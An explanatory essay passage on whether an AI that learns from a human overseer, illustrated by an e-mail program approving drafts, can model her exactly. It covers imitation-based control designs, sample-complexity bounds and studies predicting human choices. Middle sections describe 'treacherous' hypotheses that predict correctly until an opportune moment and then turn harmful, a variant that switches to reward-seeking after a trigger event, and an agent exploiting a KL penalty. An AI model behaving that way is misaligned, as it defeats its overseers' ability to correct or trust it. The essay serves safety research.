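Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which starts with random settings and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on the data, rather than testing every possible program. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant argued that for any amount of computation, this kind of local search is more efficient than comparing all the hypotheses in a class. If so, a bigger learner may gain much more from its extra computation than 20 bits of exhaustive search would suggest.

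Training may not find the true hypothesis, even if the class includes it. The same participant called it "cold comfort" that a correct model exists if the search finds a different one that is easier to reach. Another pointed out that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can express any program but cannot effectively learn every program, which fits Kearns and Valiant's result about ciphers.

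Giving the true hypothesis a positive prior weight helps a Bayesian learner because that hypothesis stays in the comparison as evidence accumulates. Training that ends with one network discards the alternatives, so if that network is wrong about dismissals, the learner has no other hypothesis to check it against.

One remedy discussed in the thread is to train several networks from different random starting points and ask the person whenever their predictions differ. This multiplies the computation needed by the number of networks, and commenters doubted that the networks would differ enough, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If ten networks learned from approvals that never involved a dismissal, all ten might give a dismissal a 95% chance of approval. The program would then approve at least 95% of dismissals without asking. Cohen agreed that such networks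 could share errors, and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

He was more optimistic about search. He argued that coming up with varied hypotheses is a large part of intelligence, so a generally intelligent learner should have a good way of doing it. Such a learner could ignore obviously wrong hypotheses and still reach roughly the same posterior as one that tests every hypothesis. He expected a good search to find any model that a human could think of. This is a good reason to expect capable learners to find useful hypotheses about people. But nobody can write down an exact hypothesis about the manager, so a search that finds every model a human could think of could still miss the true one.

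### Later designs with a trusted human

Cohen has since applied the imitator to agents that seek reward. Developers often train a language model for reward while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version that only makes predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if the earlier version is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Their penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions give, on average, that the agent rather than the imitator chose them.

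They proved that the penalty can fail even if the trusted people always behave well. For any hypothesis about the manager, the class also contains a variant that makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, such as the arrival of a draft in a new language. From then on, the variant predicts whatever actions bring the most reward. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the variant has about one-millionth of the original's prior weight. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. An imitator that averages its hypotheses therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a small probability, and after the event an agent can adopt that behaviour with a total penalty of about 20 bits.

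This can happen even if the class includes the exact truth about the manager, so realizability alone does not make an averaging imitator a safe restraint. The paper proposes using the 2021 imitator instead, which assigns no probability of its own to an action that any leading hypothesis rules out, and queries the person when the hypotheses differ. According to the paper, this imitator is intractable and needs approximation, so nobody can yet test the proposal in practice. Part of the paper's argument about ordinary imitation was tested on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and an agent trained with a penalty for departing from it exploited this, with results that the paper describes as bad though not catastrophic.

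Cohen and Hutter defended imitation without relying on a theorem about realizability. They argued that an advanced imitator would probably imitate people well, and that a program that gained total control over humanity would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever done that. This argument only requires the program to be right about that one aspect of human behavior, which is much easier than predicting every response exactly. But it assumes that the imitation is good in situations unlike any in the data, and without realizability there is no general guarantee of that.

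In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) designed an agent that seeks reward and does not have to imitate its human mentors. It hands control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls below a fixed level, and also at random times, with a probability of 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step one million. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and possibly a lot to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that it never does anything a short program could recognise unless a mentor has done it before.

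The mentor makes decisions in person, so the agent does not need an exact hypothesis about them. But the proofs do assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. For an e-mail program, the environment includes the employees who write the drafts, the customers who read them and the manager's reactions to what the program does. A program bigger than one human could still be too small to run an exact hypothesis about all of these people.

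## How much data it takes to single out one person

A program big enough to run an exact hypothesis about the manager must still pick that hypothesis out from the others in its class, using only what she does as evidence. In Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item from about a million, because the answers have 2^20 possible patterns. Similarly, if N hypotheses each predict a different pattern of responses from a person, a learner needs at least log₂ N yes-or-no responses to be sure of identifying the true one, however well it chooses its questions. Most learners can't choose every question, which can raise the number of responses they need, but most can also tolerate a few mistakes, which can lower it.

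### How many examples are enough

Suppose the manager approves or rejects each draft by a fixed rule, the drafts arrive at random from an unchanging mix, and her rule is one of the program's hypotheses. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses, ε the share of drafts the program may get wrong, and δ the probability with which it may miss that target. The program can then choose any hypothesis that fits all her responses so far, provided that the number of responses, n, is at least

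(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A hypothesis that is wrong about more than a share ε of drafts fits n random responses with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The class contains at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all n responses is at most |H| × e^(−εn). The formula gives the n that brings this bound down to δ.

If ε and δ are both 1%, a class of two hypotheses requires about 530 responses, and each doubling of the class adds about 69. If each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses (the connections between nerve cells) stored one bit, there would be 2^(10^14) hypotheses. For a class of that size, the formula gives about 7 × 10^15 responses, which would take the manager about 220 million years at one a second.

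Even then, if only one draft in ten thousand dismisses an employee, the program could be wrong about every one of those drafts. Guaranteeing that it was right about at least half of them would require an ε of 1/20,000, and she would have to keep going for 44 billion years.

The formula gives a number of responses that is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Suppose the manager approves whatever arrives before a certain moment of the day, and the class divides the day into 2^(10^14) possible moments. The program can use the latest arrival she has approved as its cutoff. It will then be wrong only about drafts that arrive between that time and the true cutoff, and about 460 responses are enough for the same 1% targets, however many moments the class includes.

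The VC dimension explains the difference. The cutoff class has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can reject an earlier draft and approve a later one. If a class has VC dimension d, its rules can produce every possible pattern of responses to some set of d drafts. Suppose one of these drafts makes up most of the mail and the other d − 1 equally share a fraction 4ε of it. After (d − 1)/(8ε) examples, on average at least half of the rare drafts will not have appeared. The program can only guess her response to those, and for some rule in the class it will guess wrong at least half the time. Its expected error is then at least ½ × ½ × 4ε, or ε.

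A class of 2^(10^14) hypotheses can have a VC dimension of up to 10^14. At that maximum, a learner would need at least about 1.25 × 10^15 examples, or 40 million years of responses, to guarantee an expected error below 1%. The amount of data needed to single out the manager therefore depends on whether possible people differ in one orderly respect, like the cutoffs, or in trillions of unrelated ones, and cannot be worked out from the size of the class alone.

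### The Bayesian version

Even if the drafts do not arrive at random, a Bayesian learner's total log loss exceeds that of a true hypothesis with prior weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits, or ln(1/w) in natural logarithms. With equal prior weights, ln(1/w) equals ln|H|, so both bounds depend on ln|H|.

For w = 2^(−10^14), the limit on the total excess is 10^14 bits. A program that gave every approval a probability of 1/2 would lose one bit per response, so the bound does not show that the learner does better than this program until it has seen at least 10^14 responses. That would take about three million years at one response a second. The bound guarantees an average excess of at most 0.01 bits per response only after 10^16 responses.

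The prior weights don't have to be equal, however. If the designer's knowledge of people makes the true hypothesis 1,024 times more probable at the start, the limit falls by 10 bits. The limit therefore depends on how many bits it takes to describe this manager to someone who already knows what the designer knows.

### What a lifetime of behaviour contains

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. An advanced typist, for instance, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The record holder in a memory contest took in 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second, and a competitor inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second.

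A person who produced 10 bits a second, day and night, would produce about 2.5 × 10^10 bits in 80 years. A learner that needed 10^14 bits to single someone out would need data from about 4,000 such lifetimes.

The estimate depends on what counts as behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. A program that handles approvals does not need to predict how the manager walks.

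Speech also gives a higher figure. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, used language models to measure how many bits a second it takes to encode recorded audiobooks. A small model needed about 28, and a much larger one about 25. Zheng and Meister's own table includes rates of up to 50 bits a second, for recognising objects. All these rates are far below the 40,000 or so bits a second that a person would have to produce to reach 10^14 bits in 80 years.

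Kamper's two figures also show that information rates depend on the predictor. The better a program predicts the manager, the less it learns from each response. If it gives her approval a 99% probability and is well calibrated, her response carries only about 0.08 bits on average.

The e-mail program receives data on far less than a lifetime of the manager's behaviour. If she decides on 50 drafts a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years, the program receives 500,000 responses, which carry at most 500,000 bits. With that much data, the formula for finite classes guarantees the 1% targets for a class of up to about 2^7,200 hypotheses. Each hypothesis could then describe her in about 7,200 bits, the length of a 900-character note.

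### As many queries as hypotheses

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that avoiding catastrophe could take vastly more data than predicting well on average. He thought the correct hypothesis about a person probably had a prior weight, w, below 2^(−10^14). The total log loss grows only with log(1/w), but he described a case in which the number of queries grows with 1/w.

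Suppose a program has eight equally likely hypotheses about the manager, one of which is true, and eight decisions to make. A wrong decision could be catastrophic. Each hypothesis differs from all the others on exactly one decision, so every decision begins with seven hypotheses that imply one choice and one that implies another. On seven of the decisions, the lone hypothesis is false. On the remaining decision, it is true and the other seven all imply the same catastrophic choice, but the program has no information about which decision that is.

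If the program asks the manager about the first decision and she sides with the majority, it can eliminate only one hypothesis. Seven are left for the second decision, and any of them could be true. In the worst case, it has to ask seven times before only the true hypothesis remains. With a million hypotheses, it might have to ask 999,999 times.

A program that averaged its hypotheses and never asked would score well on log loss, with a total excess of exactly 3 bits whichever decision is dangerous. But if the first decision is the dangerous one, the program gives the right action a probability of only 1/8, so it incurs all 3 bits on the response that matters most.

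Cohen and colleagues had noted a similar contrast between averaging all hypotheses and relying on the single most probable one. Their bound on queries is weaker still. It grows at least as fast as 1/w^4, because it contains the factors 1/w and 1/α³, and α must be smaller than w. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Quantity the bound limits | Grows with | If w is one in a million | If w is 2^(−10^14) |
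|---|---|---|---|
| Total excess log loss from averaging | log(1/w) | 20 bits | 10^14 bits |
| Total error from using the most probable hypothesis | 1/w | 10^6 | 2^(10^14) |
| Sum of cubed query probabilities for the imitator | 1/w^4 | 10^24 | 2^(4 × 10^14) |

Written out, 2^(10^14) has about 30 trillion digits.

Cohen accepted Christiano's conclusion about this case but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He argued that if the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. Each observation then eliminates a large share of the rival hypotheses, and the weight of the truth grows exponentially. To make use of this, the paper suggests letting the person make all the decisions for an initial period. If each response eliminated half the rival weight, 20 responses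 would raise a weight of one in a million to about one half.

This works as long as the false hypotheses make ordinary mistakes. Christiano was more concerned about *treacherous* hypotheses, which predict the manager correctly until an opportune moment and then make a harmful prediction. Ordinary data cannot eliminate them before that moment. Cohen agreed that the number of queries could then grow in proportion to the weight of the treacherous hypotheses divided by the weight of the true one, but he didn't think this would be very bad.

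Christiano replied that if hypotheses were a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Those 100 bits are one ten-billionth of the length, but they give the treacherous hypothesis 2^100 times as much prior weight. Cohen objected that a single hypothesis, however much weight it has, can cause only one query before the manager's answer eliminates it. Christiano answered that there would be about 2^100 treacherous hypotheses, because padding a short treacherous program with meaningless bits produces new ones. Cohen accepted this.

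Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether the treacherous hypothesis would be shorter. Cohen expected it to be longer, since it has to work out what the manager would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano pointed out that part of a program, written separately, can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A treacherous reasoner might generate its model of a person this way. The problem would disappear if people could use the same reasoning to write a short model themselves, but he thought that doing so was the hard part.

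### Kosoy's halving rule

Kosoy proposed a rule that can greatly reduce the number of queries if treacherous hypotheses have little weight. It covers decisions with two options and a manager whose responses are not random. Let w now be a known lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and m an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the treacherous ones. (Kosoy wrote δ and ε for these, but both letters have other meanings in the formula for finite classes.) The program discards every hypothesis whose weight is below w. For each draft, it then adds up the original weights of the remaining hypotheses in two separate totals, one for those that predict approval and one for those that predict rejection.

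The program takes the leading action if one side leads by more than m or the other side has no weight left. Otherwise it asks the manager. A lead greater than m is safe because that action would still lead if every treacherous hypothesis were removed, and Kosoy assumed that a learner without them is safe.

Suppose m is 1/1,000 and w is 1/1,000,000. If the weights are 0.6 for approval and 0.4 for rejection, the program approves without asking. If they are 0.5003 and 0.4997, the lead is only 0.0006, so it asks, and her answer eliminates about half the total weight. About ten such queries bring the total down to the region of 1/1,000. From then on, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of a millionth or more, so about a thousand more queries are enough. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

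log₂(1/m) + m/w = 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 queries,

compared with up to a million in Christiano's worst case. In the example with eight hypotheses, the rule saves nothing. All seven false hypotheses are treacherous there, so m is 7/8, w is 1/8 and their ratio is 7, which is also the number of queries in the worst case.

Christiano agreed that the rule settled how many queries a Bayesian learner needs when the person's responses are not random. If the responses are random, he expected the number to grow with the square of m/w, because a treacherous hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an outright mistake. In the example, that would mean about a million queries.

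He also gave "significant probability" to the ratio m/w being 2^100 or more, in which case the manager would have to answer about 10^30 queries, more than any person could. A practical learner probably runs only one hypothesis most of the time, and checking it against all the treacherous ones could multiply the computation by the same ratio. Finally, he asked whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many machines might stop to ask at the same moment.

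Kosoy argued that a very large ratio would mean that people were probably living in a simulation themselves, but later withdrew the argument. A full hypothesis has to specify both how the world works and which part of it the learner's data come from. A treacherous hypothesis might need fewer bits to locate the data if it describes someone who deliberately targets learners facing important decisions. Kosoy suggested a prior that allows every hypothesis a generous number of bits for locating the data, so that treacherous ones gain no advantage. Christiano worried that treacherous hypotheses could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, but Kosoy thought that most flaws would affect true and treacherous hypotheses alike.

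Neither of them could measure m/w, so 2^100 is a judgement about what is plausible. The estimate still matters for the manager, because even if a description of her is short enough to learn from her responses, competing treacherous hypotheses could be a few dozen bits shorter.

### Starting from what people have in common

The figure of 10^14 bits applies if the program has to learn every connection in the manager's brain separately. Zheng and Meister's article contains a much lower estimate. About 10^14 synapses with 5 bits each could store some 50 terabytes, but a brain gets its information only from the genome and experience. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 bases, which can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. A person who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would add about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes.

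Together these come to about 3.6 × 10^10 bits, nearly 3,000 times less than 10^14. Cook (2026) repeats the comparison in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* and doubts that synapses hold lasting memories at all. If they don't, the number of synapses is an even poorer guide to how long a description of a person has to be.

A great deal of experience can change many connections in a person's brain without adding much to the description of that person. The eyes alone take in about a billion bits a second, and some of this might shape the brain unnoticed. Zheng and Meister considered an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Part of the brain that handles vision reorganised itself, but the kittens could have learned only that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which takes only about 2 bits to state.

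The estimate leaves out chance. Two brains with the same genome and experiences could still grow differently, and an exact description would have to record any difference that affected behaviour. The estimate also measures only the length of the description. Someone with the manager's genome and a record of her experiences would still need a program that grows a brain from them, and the computing time to run it.

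With 3.6 × 10^10 bits, the formula for finite classes still requires about 2.5 × 10^12 responses, or 80,000 years at one a second. The more important reduction comes from what people share. Human genomes differ from one another at only a tiny fraction of sites. If that fraction is one in a thousand, about 5 megabytes are enough to specify how the manager's genome differs from a standard one. Other people also know much of what she has learned, such as English and how offices work, so a program that has already learned it from them doesn't have to learn it again from her.

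How much this saves depends on how alike people are. Suppose that 1,000 independent yes-or-no dispositions determine how a manager handles drafts. Without any knowledge of other managers, all 2^1,000 combinations are equally likely, and describing one takes 1,000 bits. If the usual answer for each disposition is known from data on other managers, describing a manager takes fewer bits on average. The formula for finite classes also holds for unequal weights if ln(1/w) replaces ln|H| and the program chooses the most probable hypothesis that fits the data. The last two columns use the 1% targets and 12,500 responses a year.

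| Share of managers with the usual answer | Bits to describe an average manager | Responses that are enough | Time at 50 a working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no knowledge) | 1,000 | 69,800 | 5.6 years |
| 90% | 469 | 33,000 | 2.6 years |
| 99% | 81 | 6,100 | 6 months |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1,250 | 5 weeks |

Singling out an unusual person takes more data. In the last row, each disposition in which the manager differs from the norm adds about 10 bits to her description. If she differs in ten, describing her takes about 100 bits instead of 11, and the program needs about six times as many responses. Knowledge of other people therefore helps least in learning how this overseer differs from them. For example, she might be unusual in refusing to approve dismissals, and that refusal would rarely show up in her responses.

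The program can also ignore any difference between possible managers that never affects a response. Two brains may differ in trillions of connections and still make the same decision about every draft, so a class of hypotheses about approvals needs only one hypothesis to cover both.

Nobody has measured how many more bits a learner needs to single out one person once it knows about other people. Zheng and Meister's figures give a rough upper limit of a few gigabytes, not counting differences due to chance, and the example with 1,000 dispositions shows that the true number could be much smaller. The number of synapses therefore does not establish that a practical learner lacks the data to single out a person.

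### When an approximate hypothesis is worth more

Data can hardly single out an exact hypothesis about the manager, even for one kind of draft. If she approves such drafts 70% of the time and a rival hypothesis puts the rate at 69%, it takes about 20,000 responses on average to favour the true hypothesis by 100 to 1. If the rival rate is 69.9%, it takes about two million. No finite number of responses can distinguish 70% from every other possible rate.

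The Bayesian loss bound does not require the learner to single out one person. It also applies to false hypotheses, so a learner can benefit from a short approximate hypothesis even if the exact one is too long to be useful. Suppose that an exact hypothesis about the manager has a prior weight of 2^(−10^10). A rough one has a prior weight of 2^(−1,000) and loses, on average, 0.01 bits more per response than the truth does. Forecasting 50% when the right figure is 56% adds about the same loss.

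After 40 years and 500,000 responses, the rough hypothesis limits the learner's expected excess loss over the truth to 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 bits, or 0.012 bits per response. The exact hypothesis gives a limit of 10^10 bits, which is useless because forecasting 50% every time would lose just 500,000 bits. The exact hypothesis gives the better guarantee only after about 10^12 responses, which would take 80 million years at the manager's pace.

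It therefore hardly matters for predicting ordinary approvals whether the class contains an exact description of her. Even if no learnable class can include her, the program may still forecast well what she will do with the next routine draft. But a limit on total loss does not protect against a rare catastrophe. In the example with eight hypotheses, a total excess loss of only 3 bits was enough for one. If a single wrongly approved dismissal would be a disaster, the program needs a hypothesis that is right about dismissals in particular, or a reliable way to recognise them and ask her.

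## How closely trained models predict people

Researchers have measured how well programs predict ordinary human decisions, and the results bear on two claims about learning from an overseer. The first is that a capable enough learner will end up with an exact model of the human, and the second is that a single person provides too little data to learn from. Most of the evidence concerns survey answers, choices in psychology experiments and chess moves. The people in these studies made their choices without seeing the predictions, so they could not react to them.

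### The noise ceiling

Nobody is perfectly consistent, so no model can predict every choice. If the manager approves a certain kind of draft 70% of the time, even an exact hypothesis about her can do no better than always predict "approve" and be right 70% of the time. Researchers call the best score any model could achieve the *noise ceiling*. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a program that predicts human chess moves, puts the ceiling in chess "far below 100%", because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

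Researchers often estimate the ceiling by asking people the same questions twice, but this estimate can be too low. If the manager decided independently on two occasions, she would agree with herself with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is 12 points below the score of an exact hypothesis. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that common methods also set the ceiling too low for models of brain recordings. The estimate can also be too high if people remember their first answers and repeat them.

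A model can reach the true ceiling on accuracy and still get the probabilities wrong. One that gave approval a probability of 51% would make the same guesses as one that gave it the correct 70%. Their log losses would differ, at 0.99 and 0.88 bits per response, but log loss is also an average, so a rare mistake, such as one about dismissals, may barely change it. High average accuracy on familiar tasks therefore does not show that the hypothesis class includes the true human. Poor performance does not rule this out, because training may have failed to find the right hypothesis.

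### Simulating people from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (which covers topics such as politics, religion and family), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

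The researchers gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would, always withholding the answer it had to predict. They first used OpenAI's GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5. They also tested Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download and retrain.

| Source of the predictions | Survey answers matched |
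|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o with the interview and other survey answers | 68.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Qwen with the interview and other survey answers | 69.0% |
| Qwen with the same information, after training on other participants | 75.2% |
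| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The newer model scored 4.5 points higher than the older one, but the smaller Qwen model overtook it after learning how other participants had answered the same questions. In a trial with 64 participants, extra reasoning made no difference to Opus 5.5. It matched about 72.4% of answers whether it wrote an average of 134 or 1,661 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request.

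The retest also gives a rough range for the noise ceiling. The probability of someone's most likely answer is at least the probability that they give the same answer twice, and at most the square root of that probability. If people answered independently both times and their dispositions had not changed, exact models of the participants would match between 79.5% and about 89% of answers. All the trained models fall below that range, so under these assumptions none of them is exact.

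The participants could still be in the hypothesis class despite the models' shortfall. Qwen gained 6.2 points from additional training without receiving any more information about the person it was simulating. That training changed the network's parameters but not its design, so the better predictor was already among the functions the network could compute, and Qwen's earlier training had not found it. The class may or may not also contain an exact model.

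The results for the economic games were less encouraging. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulations chose the options that earned the most money more often than people did. Training on other participants reduced Qwen's error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting the same answer for almost everyone.

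A model can therefore achieve a fairly low average error by predicting what people usually do. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models that predict personality from a person's writing gave predictions close to the population average. Park and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing their survey simulations with one that had no information about the person. With demographic facts alone, a simulation matched this generic version 75% of the time and the real person 61%. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic version 64% of the time and the real person 73%, so it captured something about the individual.

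When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, the accuracy of predictions based on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 24 minutes of conversation, provided roughly three-quarters of the improvement over predictions based on demographic facts. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before then.

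A separate data set, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) explains that participants repeated 17 experimental tasks in a final round so that researchers could measure their consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that basic simulations of the participants predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, which is about 87.7% of the accuracy with which participants' earlier answers predicted their later ones. The simulations reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

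### Choices in psychology experiments

Survey answers mostly concern opinions and facts about a person's life. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour more broadly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments into a data set, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured the probability each language model gave to what people did.

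Base models, which have only learned to predict text, became better at predicting people with each generation of the Qwen family, which supports the idea that capability helps. But developers usually train a base model further to make it a useful assistant, and this made the Qwen models worse at predicting people. The average decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effects are small, but they suggest that training a model to give correct answers can make it worse at predicting people, who often make mistakes.

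Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, changed the results by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The transcripts record each person's choices in order, so earlier choices may already have revealed most of what these facts could add.

A language model can also get better at predicting people when it is trained further for that purpose. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments (*Centaur*, 2024; published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They kept a tenth of the participants out of training. The resulting model, Centaur, gave these people's actual choices an average probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had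 designed for particular experiments.

Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. Its training included a game about spaceships searching for treasure on other planets. When people played a version with magic carpets instead, Centaur gave their choices an average probability of 60%, compared with 53% for Llama.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. In the paper's experiments, Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when it could not see earlier choices. A program could similarly predict that the manager will approve the next draft from the fact that she approved the last ten, without using anything in the draft.

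*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur by having it make every choice in an experiment, with its own earlier choices as the history. Its behaviour differed systematically from people's in three tasks. The Centaur researchers had reported humanlike behaviour in three simulations of their own, so the result may depend on the task. Even so, a model that gave the right probabilities after every possible history would generate sequences as varied as real people's, with the same patterns, so Centaur is not exact, however well it predicts the next choice.

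Other critics question whether Centaur works the way a mind does. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that reproducing human behaviour is a sign of humanlike mechanisms. That objection matters for psychology, but it doesn't affect whether a hypothesis is exact.

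### Strong chess players and good predictors

Chess programs surpassed people about 20 years ago, so chess lets researchers compare skill at a task with skill at predicting the humans who perform it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a program that predicts human moves. The paper compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out openings and moves made when a player was nearly out of time. The table gives each program's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

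| Program | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, smallest of three versions | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Original Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, has more than 2,000 times as many parameters as Maia-3 but predicts fewer moves correctly. Making Maia-3 about 16 times larger adds only 1.7 points. In this comparison, training on human games and a design suited to the chessboard mattered more than size.

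The strongest chess engines predict human moves poorly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the original Maia, a set of networks each trained on games by players of a particular strength. Maia predicted human moves much better than Stockfish and Leela, two engines that play far better than any person. When the researchers let Maia search through possible continuations, which usually makes an engine stronger, its predictions got worse.

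Search does not always have this effect. Allie's search is adapted to predicting people, and it raised accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%. The poor predictions of Stockfish and Leela show that a system can be much better than humans at a task without having an accurate model of how humans do it. But both are designed to win, and a highly capable system that tried to predict people might still succeed.

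Maia-3's 57.1% may also be closer to its noise ceiling than it appears, because the model is given the players' ratings but not their identities. Suppose half the players at one rating always move a knight in a given position, and the other half always move a bishop. No program given only their rating can predict more than half of these moves, while exact models of the individual players would predict all of them.

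### Learning one player's habits

A program can learn more about a particular player by training on that person's games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) did this with Maia and found that the resulting models could also identify who had played a set of games. Identification is easier than exact prediction because a player's own model only has to fit the games better than the other players' models do, even if all of them are inexact.

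The first individual models needed a lot of data. According to *Matilda* (2026), individual training improved predictions by 4 to 5 points for people with at least 5,000 games, but the ordinary Maia was often better for people with about 1,000. At 35 moves a game, 5,000 games contain 175,000 decisions. At 50 decisions a working day, the manager would need 14 years to make that many.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, a popular chess site, have played 5,000 games. Their program, Maia4All, can learn to imitate a player from 20 games. It is first trained on a varied group of "prototype" players, which requires about 2,500 games from each, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). For a new player, it starts with its description of the most similar prototype and adjusts that description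 to fit the new player's games.

With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Those games contain about 700 decisions, as many as the manager makes in 14 working days of approvals. Tang and colleagues called the improvement comparable to what earlier work achieved with 5,000 games, although 1.8 percentage points is well below the 4 to 5 that *Matilda* reports for that work.

A small amount of data about one person can therefore improve predictions if the program has already learned from many other people. This fits the earlier calculation that shared dispositions greatly reduce the data needed to single out one manager. But Maia4All still gets nearly half of all moves wrong, and its accuracy score does not separate its own errors from the players' inconsistency. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* points out that move accuracy fails to capture the natural variability of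 human decisions. If a player chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a program that always predicts the first gets the same score as an exact model, even though it treats the second move as impossible.

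## When the human reacts to the machine's own outputs

The survey participants and chess players in these studies never saw the forecasts of their behavior. But an overseer sees much of what her machine produces, and her next response may depend on it. What she reacts to determines whether an exact hypothesis about her is still possible.

### Past outputs, forecasts and copies

In the simplest case, the manager reacts to what the program has already sent. An exact hypothesis about her already accounts for this, because the history it works from includes the program's outputs as text. The program doesn't need a model of itself to predict her next response, because it makes no difference how the program produced that text. Predicting her responses many drafts ahead is harder because they will depend on drafts that don't exist yet, but the program can still work out what she would do after any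 given series of drafts.

A different problem arises if she sees a forecast of her own decision. Suppose the program displays, next to each draft, the probability that she will approve it, and this number influences her. Let r(p) be the true probability that she approves the draft after seeing the forecast p. The forecast is correct only if r(p) = p. A forecast that meets this condition is a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct after the person it describes has reacted to it.

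An exact hypothesis is still possible in this case, because the displayed forecast is part of the text in the history and r is an ordinary function of that forecast. The program could therefore have an exact model of how she reacts to every forecast and still have no correct forecast to show her.

Finally, the manager may predict what the program will do, or run a copy of it, before she responds. If she predicts from a rough idea of the program's habits, an exact hypothesis about her needs to include only that rough idea, which takes no more computation than the rest of her thinking. If she works out the program's policy exactly or runs a real copy, her response depends on the result of the program's own computation, so an exact hypothesis about her must contain the program.

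### The person who does the opposite

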